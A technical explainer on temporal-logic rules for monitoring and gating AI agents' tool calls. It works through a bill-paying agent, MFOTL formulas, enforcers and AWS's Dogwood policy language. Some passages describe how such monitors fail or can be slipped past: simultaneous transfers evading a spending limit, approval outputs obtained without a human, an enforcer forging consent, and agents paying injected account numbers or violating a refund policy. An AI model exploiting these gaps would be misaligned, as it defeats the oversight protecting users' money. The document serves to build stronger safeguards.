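# First-order and parametric temporal rules for the arguments of agents' tool calls

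## Why some rules must carry values from one tool call to another

A temporal rule restricts the order or timing of events. For example, it might forbid a payment before the user has confirmed it, or a deletion without an earlier backup. Computer scientists write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "once" to ordinary logic. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads the record of a running system and reports where it breaks a rule. Some rules also require an account number or amount in one event to match the value in an earlier event, or require amounts spread over many events to stay under a total. First-order and parametric temporal rules can express these links between values.

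Rules of this kind have become relevant to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools. A tool is a function that performs a task such as reading a mailbox, changing an order or sending money. The model proposes a call by naming a tool and filling in its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model. One argument can make a transfer harmless or disastrous, and which it is can often be judged only from earlier events.

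### Events, traces and a payment agent

An event is a recorded tool-call request, tool response, error or user action, with a name and argument values. A trace is the time-stamped sequence of events from one session or account, and each position in it is a time point. Systems differ in how much they record. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records the tool's name, arguments, result and position for each step. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the state behind the tools, because the call history may not show who owns an order. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve fields per event, including a timestamp, the recipient and an approval identifier.

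A rule cannot rely on an event that never happens. Kekatos and colleagues found only one user message in each of 6,899 recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, so the user never gets a turn to confirm a proposed payment. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user gives permission before a call that changes data.

Take an agent that pays bills for one user. The event confirm(x, y) is a user action: the user confirms a payment of y euros to recipient x. The event pay(x, y) is the agent's request to make that payment. Two rules apply:

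- The payment rule: the agent may call pay(x, y) only if confirm(x, y) occurred earlier.
- The spending cap: the payments of one day must not exceed 500 euros.

One morning's trace, without the tool's responses, looks like this.

| Time point | Clock time | Event | Total requested that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 09:00 | confirm(Lena, 120) | 0 |
| 1 | 09:01 | pay(Lena, 120) | 120 |
| 2 | 09:10 | confirm(Omar, 300) | 120 |
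| 3 | 09:12 | pay(Omar, 350) | 470 |
| 4 | 09:30 | confirm(Lena, 80) | 470 |
| 5 | 09:30 | pay(Lena, 80) | 550 |

Time point 3 breaks the payment rule because the user confirmed 300 euros for Omar and the agent asked for 350. Time point 5 satisfies the payment rule but takes the total past the cap. Time points 4 and 5 have the same clock time, so only their positions determine their order.

As worded, the payment rule lets one confirmation cover any number of identical payments, so a second pay(Lena, 120) would pass. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which a confirmation covers one exact proposal and works only once.

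Companies already sell and need such rules. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for a feature of its agent platform, gives the example of a rule that allows a share sale only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. Kamath and colleagues used a retail benchmark's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still tried to refund a credit-card purchase to a PayPal account when the customer insisted. In customer-service tasks, Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped 1,702 calls from five smaller models, including 338 that would have changed data without the customer's confirmation.

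### Always, once and since

Propositional temporal logic, whose standard form is linear temporal logic (LTL), starts from a finite set of propositions, each true or false at every time point. In the definition that Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, use, a trace is a sequence of sets, and a proposition holds at a time point if it belongs to the set there. With the two propositions *confirm* and *pay*, the morning's trace becomes

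{confirm}, {pay}, {confirm}, {pay}, {confirm}, {pay}.

Formulas combine propositions with "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (→), and with temporal operators. Three of these matter most here. At time point i:

- always A holds if A holds at i and at every later time point;
- once A holds if A holds at some time point j ≤ i;
- A since B holds if B holds at some j ≤ i and A holds at every time point after j, up to and including i.

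"Once A" is a special case of "since" whose left side is always true. LTL also has future operators, such as "next" and "until". Past operators suit rules about permission, because the events that determine whether a call is allowed have already happened when the agent requests it.

The nearest propositional relative of the payment rule is

`always (pay → once confirm)`.

On the morning's trace "once confirm" becomes true at time point 0 and stays true, so every payment passes, including the 350 euros to Omar. After the first confirmation of the session the formula no longer restricts anything. "Since" helps if the user can also withdraw consent: `always (pay → (not revoke since confirm))` accepts a payment only if some confirmation has no later revocation. One can go further and demand a fresh confirmation for each payment, with the help of the operator "previous", which refers to the time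 point just before:

`always (pay → previous (not pay since confirm))`.

This formula would stop a second payment to Lena that relied on the same confirmation as the first. It still accepts the payment to Omar because a confirmation came just before it. That confirmation was for a different amount, but the formula cannot refer to amounts.

### What a finite set of propositions cannot separate

If time point 3 is replaced by pay(Omar, 300), the new trace obeys the payment rule, but in terms of *confirm* and *pay* it is still the same sequence of six sets. Every formula over these two propositions therefore has the same truth value on both traces, whichever operators it uses.

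More propositions help less than one might expect. They need not be bare names: *Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors* (2020) points out that a proposition can be a test on the current event's data, such as "the number is 3 or above 10". So one could add "the recipient is Omar" or "the amount exceeds 200". But n propositions yield at most 2ⁿ different sets. With ten propositions there are at most 1,024 kinds of event, and among 1,025 recipients there must be two, call them X and X′, for whom confirm(X, 100) and confirm(X′, 100) produce the same set. Now compare two traces:

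- confirm(X, 100), pay(X, 100), which obeys the payment rule;
- confirm(X′, 100), pay(X, 100), which breaks it.

Both turn into the same sequence of sets. The argument works for every n, as long as there are more than 2ⁿ possible recipients and each proposition depends only on the current event. When an agent finds new account numbers in incoming invoices, nobody can fix the list of recipients in advance.

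Software engineers met the same limit well before there were tool-using agents. *Monitoring events that carry data*, by Havelund, Reger and colleagues, describes the events that early monitors handled as "just names", but practice soon required events with arguments. *Monitoring Modulo Theories*, by Decker, Leucker and Thoma, gives the example of the LTL rule "after a lock, no access until the unlock". This rule works for a single resource but is too strict for several, because a lock on one forbids access to all the others. It raises false alarms because it doesn't link each access to the resource that was locked, whereas a payment rule that fails to link values misses violations.

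In recorded agent runs, checking payments against data from earlier calls reduced false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues describe two AgentDojo banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, get the past transactions, send money. The harmless run pays a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions, while the attacked run pays an account number that occurs only in an email. They then compared two rules on all of GPT-4o's banking runs. A rule that in effect flagged every financial action caught 79.2% of the successful attacks and fired on 44.0% of the harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data caught 70.0% and fired on 24.0%. The improvement came from one added condition, that the payee's account number match a value recorded earlier. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, though in a pool of 700 from all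 models the second rule removed 75 false alarms. Its 24.0% false-alarm rate is still far too high for most uses.

The spending cap poses a different problem because it needs a sum over events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that past-time LTL has no numeric aggregation, and that a bound on a rate over a rolling window needs either a finite encoding or a richer language. For whole euros, a finite encoding of the cap could have one case for each running total from 0 to 500 and one more for "over". In cents, that makes 50,002 cases, and a rolling window needs still more because old payments have to drop out of the total.

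### Two ways of staying propositional

The payment rule could be written out once for each pair of values:

`always (pay_Lena_120 → once confirm_Lena_120)`,

and so on. With 200 recipients and 1,000 possible amounts this makes 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 formulas over 400,000 propositions. Each new recipient adds another 1,000 formulas. If the amounts run from one cent to 1,000 euros in steps of a cent, there are 100,000 of them and the count rises to 20 million. A program can generate the formulas, so size alone need not rule the method out. The worse trouble is a recipient outside the list. No formula mentions that recipient, so the payment passes unless someone adds a rule against all unlisted payments, and such a rule also blocks a payment to a new supplier that the user has just confirmed. The method suits a small and stable domain, for instance three accounts that belong to the user.

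Elkoussy and Perez avoid the list by having their program collect values from the trace and make one copy of the formula for each. For the morning's trace, it makes three copies of the payment rule, one per payment requested. This works for recipients nobody had foreseen, but the rule's author then writes a formula with variables and "for every", which is already first-order.

Another option is to keep a single formula, `always (pay → args_confirmed)`, and let a program decide at each payment whether *args_confirmed* is true. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) built a full system that works this way in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their events can have argument values from an infinite range, but their logic stays propositional because code decides whether each proposition is true, using the current event and stored context values and counters. The counting argument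 above no longer applies because the proposition now depends on earlier events.

The drawback is that the payment rule is now in the code. If the program stores separate lists of confirmed recipients and confirmed amounts, then after time point 2 of the morning's trace it would accept pay(Omar, 120), although the user confirmed 120 euros only for Lena. If it stores only the latest confirmation, it would refuse a delayed payment to Lena that the user had properly confirmed before turning to Omar. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the formulas would find neither mistake. A tool that searches for conflicts between rules has the same difficulty, because it receives only the name *args_confirmed*. Xiao and colleagues partly address this by giving their conflict checker the arithmetic relations between numeric tests, for example that "at most 5 calls" excludes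 "more than 7 calls".

Code can also be checked. Sankar and colleagues write their tests in Lean 4, a language in which one can both run a definition and prove theorems about it, and they proved that their evaluator agrees with the formal meaning of the temporal operators. Human reviewers still had to check whether a given test compared the right fields. In a first-order formula, the comparison is part of the rule's text, because the same x and y appear in both pay(x, y) and confirm(x, y).

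### Three jobs with different costs

What a rule costs to use depends on what one asks of it.

**Checking a finished trace.** Given a rule and a complete record, the checker determines whether the record obeys the rule and, if not, where it fails. Theorists call this the word problem. Bauer and colleagues report that, for LTL, an algorithm can solve it in time proportional to the length of the formula times the length of the trace. Auditors do this check, as does anyone who replays recorded runs to try out a new rule.

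A gate must check each proposed call before it runs, using only what has happened so far and ideally without slowing down as the session grows. For a propositional rule, it needs only a fixed amount of memory, which *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* contrasts with the first-order case. For example, it can evaluate "once confirm" by keeping a single bit. For the payment rule, it has to keep every confirmed pair that might still matter. Peled and Havelund (2018), in *Runtime Verification*, call first-order monitoring "drastically more challenging" than propositional monitoring.

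Rules about the future are hard for a gate to enforce, even when they involve no data. If every payment must eventually have a receipt, no unfinished trace proves a violation, and Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules to the check after the run. In general, a gate would ideally determine whether every possible continuation breaks the rule. Bauer and colleagues show that this problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL. It can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Unlike the receipt rule, the payment rule does not require this check, because later events cannot change the verdict on a payment.

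A gate also changes the trace it checks. Checking the morning's trace afterwards finds two violations, one of each rule. A gate would have refused the 350 euros to Omar at time point 3, so the total after Lena's 80 euros would have been 200 and no payment would have broken the cap. The agent may also react to a refusal. In tests by Elkoussy and Perez, blocking a call with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models, while a harsher version that ended the run after repeated violations was the worst of three settings for four of them. Replaying old runs therefore predicts a gate's decisions only up to its first refusal. For the cap, the gate also has to add the proposed payment to the total before it decides. AWS does this by counting the current request whenever a condition refers to the same action.

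**Analysing rules without a trace.** Suppose a colleague adds the rule that the user may confirm a payment only after the agent has requested it with pay(x, y). Together with the payment rule, this makes every payment impossible, because each event now has to wait for the other. A check of past records may not reveal the mistake, since an empty trace obeys both rules, and a gate would refuse every payment. To find the mistake in advance, one has to ask whether any possible trace, with any values, obeys both rules and contains a payment. For LTL, this question is again PSPACE-complete. For first-order temporal logics, it is in general undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every set of rules, even where a gate can check each of those rules against the events so far.

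## Writing the rule in first-order temporal logic

In metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), *confirm* and *pay* can take arguments, which they cannot do in propositional logic. MFOTL also has variables, quantifiers over data values, and time windows, so the payment rule fits in one line.

### Syntax and meaning

This definition follows *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues), with words in place of some of its symbols. A term is a variable, such as x, or a constant, such as Lena or 120. The simplest formulas are `true` and events with terms as arguments, such as `confirm(x, 120)`. If A and B are formulas, so are `not A`, `A and B`, `∃x A` ("for some value of x, A") and four temporal formulas, `previous[I] A`, `next[I] A`, `A since[I] B` and `A until[I] B`. I is an interval of whole numbers, such as [0,60], that limits the distance in clock time. Without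 an interval there is no limit.

A formula with variables is true or false only once the variables have values. The definition therefore refers to a time point i and a binding v, and "v, i ⊨ A" means that A holds at i under v. Write τᵢ for the clock time at i. Then:

- v, i ⊨ e(t₁, …, tₙ) if the event e, with the values that v gives to t₁, …, tₙ, occurs at i;
- v, i ⊨ not A if A does not hold at i under v;
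- v, i ⊨ A and B if both hold at i under v;
- v, i ⊨ ∃x A if there is a value d such that A holds at i once v assigns d to x;
- v, i ⊨ previous[I] A if i > 0, A holds at i − 1, and τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁ lies in I;
- v, i ⊨ next[I] A if A holds at i + 1 and τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ lies in I;
- v, i ⊨ A since[I] B if B holds at some j ≤ i with τᵢ − τⱼ in I, and A holds at every k with j < k ≤ i;
- v, i ⊨ A until[I] B if B holds at some j ≥ i with τⱼ − τᵢ in I, and A holds at every k with i ≤ k < j.

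The remaining operators are abbreviations. `once[I] A` stands for `true since[I] A`, and `eventually[I] A` for `true until[I] A`. `always A` stands for `not eventually not A`, `∀x A` ("for every value of x, A") for `not ∃x not A`, and `A → B` for `not (A and not B)`.

In this definition, a time point can contain a set of events. If a logger puts all events with the same clock time into one set, it loses their order. Lena's confirmation and payment at 09:30 would then satisfy the payment rule even if the request came first. A log for such rules should give every event its own time point.

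### Building the payment rule

From here on, the rule also requires the confirmation to be at most one hour old. The formula is built from its innermost part outward.

1. `confirm(x, y)` holds only at the time point where the user confirms y euros to x.
2. `once[0,60] confirm(x, y)` holds for the following hour too, with clock time in minutes.
3. `pay(x, y) → once[0,60] confirm(x, y)` ties the payment to that confirmation. The two events share x and y, so they must agree on both values.
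4. `∀x ∀y` in front extends this to every recipient and every amount.
5. `always` extends it to every time point.

The result is

`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → once[0,60] confirm(x, y))`.

The next table evaluates the part after "always" on the morning's trace. Two later payments, at time points 6 and 7, show the effect of the window.

| Time point | Clock time | Event | Pairs confirmed in the past 60 minutes | Does the rule hold here? |
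|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 09:00 | confirm(Lena, 120) | (Lena, 120) | yes, no payment |
| 1 | 09:01 | pay(Lena, 120) | (Lena, 120) | yes |
| 2 | 09:10 | confirm(Omar, 300) | (Lena, 120), (Omar, 300) | yes, no payment |
| 3 | 09:12 | pay(Omar, 350) | (Lena, 120), (Omar, 300) | **no** |
| 4 | 09:30 | confirm(Lena, 80) | (Lena, 120), (Omar, 300), (Lena, 80) | yes, no payment |
| 5 | 09:30 | pay(Lena, 80) | (Lena, 120), (Omar, 300), (Lena, 80) | yes |
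| 6 | 10:05 | pay(Omar, 300) | (Omar, 300), (Lena, 80) | yes, 55 minutes old |
| 7 | 10:05 | pay(Lena, 120) | (Omar, 300), (Lena, 80) | **no**, 65 minutes old |

Although "for every x and y" covers infinitely many values, only one pair per row needs checking. For any pair that doesn't match the payment the agent is making at that moment, the left side of the implication is false, so the implication holds.

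The full formula, with "always", is false at time point 0 because the rule fails later. That result is of little use to an auditor, so in practice a monitor leaves out "always" and reports each time point and binding for which the rest of the formula fails. Here, those are x = Omar and y = 350 at time point 3, and x = Lena and y = 120 at time point 7.

### Formulas that look right

**Separate conditions for recipient and amount.** An author who thinks of the confirmation as two checks might write

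`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → (once[0,60] ∃z confirm(x, z)) and (once[0,60] ∃z confirm(z, y)))`.

This formula accepts a payment when the user has confirmed some amount for its recipient and has confirmed its amount for some recipient. Suppose the user confirms 50 euros for Ana and 900 euros for Ben, and the agent then requests pay(Ana, 900). The first condition holds with z = 50 and the second with z = Ben, so the gate lets 900 euros go to Ana. After n confirmations with different recipients and different amounts, the formula accepts n² different payments, although the user approved only n.

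The same mistake can also be in the log, where changing the formula can't fix it. If an application asks for the recipient on one screen and the amount on another, and records them as two unrelated events, the trace may no longer show which amount belonged to which recipient. Recording one event with both values fixes this.

**Quantifiers in the wrong place.** Each of these variants differs from the correct formula only in its quantifiers or parentheses:

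- `always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → ∃x ∃y once[0,60] confirm(x, y))`. The inner quantifiers give x and y new values, so any recent confirmation permits any payment. The formula is no stronger than the propositional one with a time limit.
- `always ∃x ∃y (pay(x, y) → once[0,60] confirm(x, y))`. No trace of real payments violates this formula. At each time point there is some pair that the agent is not paying, and for that pair the implication holds.
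- `(always ∀x ∀y pay(x, y)) → once[0,60] confirm(x, y)`. Here the parentheses end too early. The left side would require payments of every amount to every recipient at every time point, which never happens, so again nothing violates the formula.

The last variant has a second defect, because no quantifier binds x and y on the right. Some tools reject such a formula. Under the definition by Hublet and colleagues, a trace satisfies a formula with free variables if at least one binding makes it true, so the mistake could pass without warning. Two of the three variants never report a violation, so their output looks the same as it would if the agent had followed the rule. A simple precaution is to run every new formula on one short trace that it should reject.

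The order of a quantifier and "always" can also matter. The formula `∃r always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → once review(r, x, y))` requires the same reviewer to have seen every payment in a session. If it starts with `always ∃r` instead, each payment still needs a reviewer, but it can be a different one each time.

**A condition that the current request satisfies.** "Once" includes the present. Take the rule that an agent may pay only recipients whom it has paid before, written as

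`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → once ∃z pay(x, z))`.

Every payment passes, because the payment under review is itself a payment to x. Writing `previous once` instead of `once` fixes this by starting the search one time point earlier. The fix is less exact with a time window, because `previous once[0,60]` measures the hour from the previous time point. If three hours pass without any events, a payment made just before the gap would still count. Starting the window at 1, as in `once[1,60]`, excludes everything with the current clock time. With that change, the payment rule would refuse Lena's 80 euros at time point 5, because the user confirmed the payment within the same minute.

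The same mistake has the opposite effect in a prohibition. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. If the rule's condition matched transfer requests, it would also match the current request, and the gate would refuse every transfer. AWS's version matches only completed transfers, so the request under review does not trigger it.

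### An approval that works once

To make a confirmation good for a single payment, one can require that the agent has not made the same payment since the user confirmed it:

`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → once[0,60] confirm(x, y) and previous (not pay(x, y) since confirm(x, y)))`.

"Previous" is necessary here because without it, "not pay(x, y)" would have to hold at the time point of the payment itself, and a gate would refuse every request.

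The time limit is a separate condition so that the hour is measured back from the payment itself. Splitting the conditions is safe this time because a single confirmation always meets both. The "since" part guarantees a confirmation after the last identical payment, and the "once" part guarantees one from the past hour. If the confirmation from the past hour came before the last identical payment, the one after that payment is more recent, so it also falls within the hour.

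The formula fails when a user has two identical bills to pay. Suppose the user confirms 120 euros for Lena twice in a row and the agent then tries to make both payments. After the first payment, "not pay(Lena, 120) since confirm(Lena, 120)" is false because a payment follows both confirmations, so the gate refuses the second payment although the user approved it. "Since" tests only whether a confirmation came after the last payment, not how many there were.

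Counting solves this. Let #A be the number of time points up to now, including the present one, at which A holds. The rule becomes

`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → #pay(x, y) ≤ #confirm(x, y))`.

| Time point | Event | Version with "since" | Version with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | confirm(Lena, 120) | | |
| 1 | confirm(Lena, 120) | | |
| 2 | pay(Lena, 120) | allow | allow, 1 ≤ 2 |
| 3 | pay(Lena, 120) | refuse | allow, 2 ≤ 2 |
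| 4 | pay(Lena, 120) | refuse | refuse, 3 > 2 |

The version with "since" never allows more payments than the user confirmed, but it refuses some that it should allow. An author who expects few repeated bills may accept that. The grammar above has no operator for counting, so the second version needs an extension of MFOTL with aggregation, which computes counts and sums over bindings.

A time limit complicates the counts. Suppose the user confirms the same pair at 09:00 and 09:20, and the agent pays at 09:50 and 10:10. Both payments are legitimate because the first can use the 09:00 confirmation and the second can use the 09:20 one, which is then 50 minutes old. But if both counts cover only the past hour, at 10:10 they include two payments and one confirmation, so the gate refuses the second payment. The error is again on the strict side, because the gate still refuses any payment that has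 no unused confirmation from the past hour. If earlier payments have used up every confirmation from that hour, those payments also fell within the hour, and together with the new one they outnumber the confirmations.

An identifier avoids counting altogether. If the system gives each confirmation a fresh number k, and the agent must pass that number along with the payment, the rule is

`always ∀k ∀x ∀y (pay(k, x, y) → once[0,60] confirm(k, x, y) and not previous once ∃u ∃w pay(k, u, w))`.

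Two bills for 120 euros now have different numbers, and each number can be used only once. The event record that Kekatos and colleagues propose already has a field for an approval identifier. When the application can supply one, this is the best of the three versions because it is exact and stays within the basic grammar.

All three rules depend on whether the trace includes refused requests. Suppose the gate refuses a confirmed payment because of the spending cap, but the trace still records the request as pay(x, y). The refused request then uses up the confirmation, so a second attempt the next morning fails even though the cap has reset. The trace for these rules should therefore contain only the payments the gate allowed.

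### Rules a gate can decide, and rules it must act on

Because the part of the payment rule after "always" has only past operators, a gate can allow or block each request as soon as it arrives. The gate adds the proposed event to the trace, evaluates the formula, and removes the event if the formula fails. Removing the payment event makes the left side of the implication false, so the rule holds again.

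Now suppose that each payment needs a receipt within the hour:

`always ∀x ∀y (pay(x, y) → eventually[0,60] receipt(x, y))`.

At the time of the payment, nobody knows whether the agent will send the receipt. The gate could refuse all payments, which would satisfy the rule but make the agent useless. It could allow the payment and report the missing receipt an hour later, when it is too late to prevent the violation. If the rule has to hold, some component must send the receipt when the agent does not. Researchers call a condition on the past a provision and a duty about the future an obligation.

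Hublet and colleagues published WhyEnf, a tool for both, in 2024. They call such a program an enforcer. Whoever sets it up sorts the events into three classes: those the enforcer can suppress, those it can cause, and those it can only observe. The enforcer can act at three points. Before a suppressable action, it can stop that action or cause others. After an action it can only observe, it can cause others in response. Just before each clock tick, it can cause an action even if nothing else has happened.

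The third occasion is the one that matters for deadlines. One example is the European data-protection duty to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. In the example trace, a user asks on day 10 for a data item to be deleted, and WhyEnf records an obligation to have it deleted within 30 days. The remaining time is 29 days on day 11 and one day on day 39. The enforcer does nothing during this period because the system may still delete the data by itself. On day 40, no time is left, so the enforcer orders the deletion before the clock moves on.

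The receipt rule would work the same way, because the payment already fixes both arguments of receipt(x, y). Other rules leave an argument open. For example, the rule that every customer question needs some answer within an hour has `eventually[0,60] ∃z answer(x, z)` on the right side. Any value of z is enough to cause a formula of the form ∃z A, and the published algorithm uses 0. The customer would therefore receive the answer "0" after 60 minutes, and the trace would obey the rule. Obligations of this kind are safe to automate only where the required action is mechanical, such as deleting data, sending a notice or releasing a lock.

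User actions should be classed as events that the enforcer can only observe. WhyEnf's type checker determines whether the enforcer has enough control over events to guarantee a formula. It would accept the payment rule if the enforcer can suppress pay(x, y), but also if the enforcer can cause confirm(x, y), because a confirmation in the same instant satisfies "once". In the second case, the enforcer could satisfy the formula by forging the user's consent.

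Some rules can be written in the logic but not enforced. Hublet and colleagues tested seven formulas for data-protection duties and could enforce six. The exception required the system to eventually use all the data it collects, which their enforcer could not ensure because it could stop uses of data but not cause them. Another formula required data to be deleted eventually but set no deadline. WhyEnf could enforce it only by adding one, so it may delete data earlier than the formula requires.

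An enforcer must also be fast enough that the time between two clock ticks exceeds the sum of the system's reaction time, two message delays and the enforcer's worst delay. WhyEnf kept up on all six formulas in a replay of a real log, with 3,846 time points from 515 days, at up to 400,000 times its original speed. Its worst delay was 96 milliseconds. The test used a replay because the researchers had no access to the live system, and it leaves out message delays. EnfPoly, an older tool that can act only in response to events, never took longer than about one millisecond on the two formulas that concern only the past, after the researchers had rewritten them by hand. A simpler gate is the better choice for a rule such as the payment rule, which needs no caused actions.

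### Dogwood, a policy language built on MFOTL

AWS released the policy language Dogwood in August 2026 with the post *Introducing Dogwood: runtime verification for AI agents*. Dogwood extends Cedar, an earlier AWS language for access rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by someone (the principal) on something (the resource), based only on the current request. Dogwood keeps this form and adds a `when temporal { … }` block for conditions on the history. All Cedar rules remain valid in Dogwood. As in Cedar, the engine refuses a request unless some permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

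According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's temporal operators are macros that expand into formulas of a subset of MFOTL. `formerly within 1h` corresponds to `once[0,60]`, and `since within 1h` to `since[0,60]`. There are also operators for counts and sums. Before each decision, the interpreter evaluates the temporal condition on the event history and passes the result to Cedar as another field of the request. As a result, Cedar's tools for analysing rules in advance do not cover temporal conditions.

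Each tool can produce three kinds of event, which AWS defines as follows.

| Kind | When the engine records it | Values it carries |
|---|---|---|
| request | for each authorised request | the tool's inputs |
| response | when the tool returns successfully | inputs and outputs |
| error | when the engine denies the request or the tool fails | inputs |

Every event also carries the principal, the resource, a request number and a session number. A denied call becomes an error event, so it cannot use up an approval in a rule that matches requests or responses.

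The separate record of outputs makes it possible to compare what one tool returned with what the agent passes to another. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account that it looked up within the past hour. With shortened names, the rule reads:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"get_account_balance"::response{
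        eventResource: resource,
        output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
    }
};
```

`output.accountId` comes from the earlier lookup, and `context.input.toAccount` is the destination in the current request. The engine denies the transfer if the agent looks up one account and then tries to pay another, or if it invents an account number. The lookup needs its own permit, because without one the engine would deny it and record an error, and the condition on the transfer could never match.

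The rule contains no ∀x or ∀y because the engine evaluates it once for each request, with that request's values already filled in. This removes most opportunities for the quantifier errors described above, but the error with Ana and Ben is still possible. The payment rule must compare the recipient and the amount inside one pair of braces, so that both comparisons apply to the same event, as in AWS's share-sale example. Two `formerly` conditions joined by "and", one for each value, would again accept a payment of 900 euros to Ana.

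A permit rule also differs from the implication in the MFOTL formula, which restricts every payment. A permit with a temporal condition allows payments that meet the condition, but it doesn't stop another rule from allowing the rest. If a colleague adds a permit without that condition for the same tool, payments pass without confirmation. A forbid rule for unconfirmed payments would prevent this, because it overrides every permit.

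Dogwood's events come from tool calls, so a user's "yes" in the chat is not an event. The share-sale rule therefore uses a tool for approval, ApproveSale, and requires `output.approved` to be true. If the agent can obtain that output without a human decision, the temporal condition holds even though nobody approved the sale. Approvals from an earlier session don't count, because AWS limits the history to events with the same session number. When someone adds or changes a temporal rule, the service ends the open sessions, and agents start again with an empty history.

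AWS also gives an example rule for single-use approvals, which permits a transfer if an approval occurred within the past hour and no transfer has completed since then. For brevity, the rule doesn't match the account or amount, so an approval for Lena would cover a transfer to Omar. A rule author can add the missing comparisons to both sides of "since".

Parallel calls are harder for this rule to handle because it matches completed transfers. If the agent requests two transfers at the same moment, both pass, since neither has completed when the engine decides on the other. InfoQ describes the same problem with spending limits, where three simultaneous transfers get past a check that sums over responses. Matching requests instead would fix this, but the current request would then block itself. The version with counts avoids both problems because it compares the number of requests, including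 the current one, with the number of approvals.

A delay can also cause a wrong refusal. The engine records a response shortly after the call completes, so if an agent sends the transfer immediately after the approval, the approval may not yet be in the history. AWS advises waiting for the earlier result before sending the dependent request.

Dogwood is now used outside AWS's agent platform, where it started. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that calls a Dogwood engine before each shell command, Python action, tool call and network request, and keeps one history for all of them. A rule can therefore block web requests after the agent has read customer data, whichever program read it. The engine has no record of files that the owner let the agent access directly, so rules about reading files don't affect them.

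Dogwood does not yet support obligations, which are rules about what must eventually happen, though InfoQ lists them among AWS's plans. The receipt rule therefore still needs either a check after the run or an enforcer that can send the receipt.

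## Deciding when two argument values are the same

The payment rule mentions x and y twice, so a monitor has to check whether the values in pay(x, y) equal those in confirm(x, y). This was easy on the morning's trace because each value was written only one way. In real tool calls, a confirmation screen may record an amount as 120 while the agent writes 120.00, and an account number may or may not contain spaces.

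The next table takes the three payments from that morning, with the first amount spelled differently, and compares the amounts in three ways.

| Time point | User confirmed | Agent requests | Same text | Same number of cents | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lena, 120 | Lena, 120.00 | **refuse** | allow | allow |
| 3 | Omar, 300 | Omar, 350 | refuse | refuse | **allow** |
| 5 | Lena, 80 | Lena, 80 | allow | allow | allow |

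Comparing text is too strict, because the gate refuses a confirmed payment when the amounts differ only by two zeros that don't change the value. The 20% tolerance is too loose, because it lets the agent send Omar 50 euros more than the user confirmed, though it may seem a sensible allowance for fees.

A comparison that is too strict treats two forms of the same value as different. For a permission such as the payment rule, this error is usually less harmful than the opposite one, since the user can confirm again. It is the more dangerous error for a prohibition, such as a rule that forbids payments to blocked accounts, because a gate that compares text will allow the payment if the agent writes a blocked account number with different spacing.

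### Why "similar enough" does not work

A relation that stands in for equality must be reflexive (every value equals itself), symmetric (if a equals b, then b equals a) and transitive (if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c). Anyone who writes the same x in two places in a formula assumes all three properties. A monitor that looks up confirmed pairs in a table also relies on them, because it stores each value in one place.

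Careless code can easily break the first two. Suppose a gate strips spaces from the account number in a payment but not from the one in the confirmation. If both contain "DE89 3704", the gate compares "DE893704" with "DE89 3704" and finds no match, so the value doesn't equal itself. The relation isn't symmetric either, because a confirmation without spaces covers a payment with them, but a confirmation with spaces doesn't cover a payment without them.

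Approximate matching is not transitive. Suppose two names count as the same if they differ in at most one letter. Then Lena matches Lana, and Lana matches Lara, but Lena doesn't match Lara. If an agent may pay only recipients it has paid before, and it has paid only Lena, the gate blocks a payment to Lara. But if the agent pays Lana first, the gate allows that payment and then allows one to Lara.

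A tolerance can also make it unclear which single-use approval a payment uses up. Suppose amounts match within one euro, the user confirms payments of 300 and 302 euros to Omar, and the agent pays him 301. Both confirmations match, and the gate will allow a later payment of 303 euros only if it used up the one for 300.

One repair is to treat all values connected by a chain of matches as the same. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, does this in its table of look-alike characters. It accepts that the test is sometimes too inclusive, because measuring how close characters are would need more computation and more detailed data. The repair is useless for amounts, because if 300 matches 301 and 301 matches 302, the chain continues until every amount matches every other.

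Rounding gives a transitive relation, but its borders are arbitrary. Rounded to whole euros, 299.51 and 300.49 are equal, but 300.49 and 300.51 are not. A rule author who wants a tolerance should write it into the formula as an arithmetic condition on two separate amounts and leave equality exact.

### One canonical form, applied once

The reliable method is to convert equivalent values to a single agreed representation, their canonical form. If c(x) is the canonical form of x, then x and y count as the same exactly when c(x) = c(y). This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive for any function c, because equality is.

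The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a canonical form for each field of each tool. "String" is too coarse a category, since removing spaces is right for a bank account number and wrong for a file name.
2. Convert each value once, when the system records the event, and reject any value that the conversion cannot handle.
3. Pass the converted value to the tool.
4. Store the original beside it for audit.

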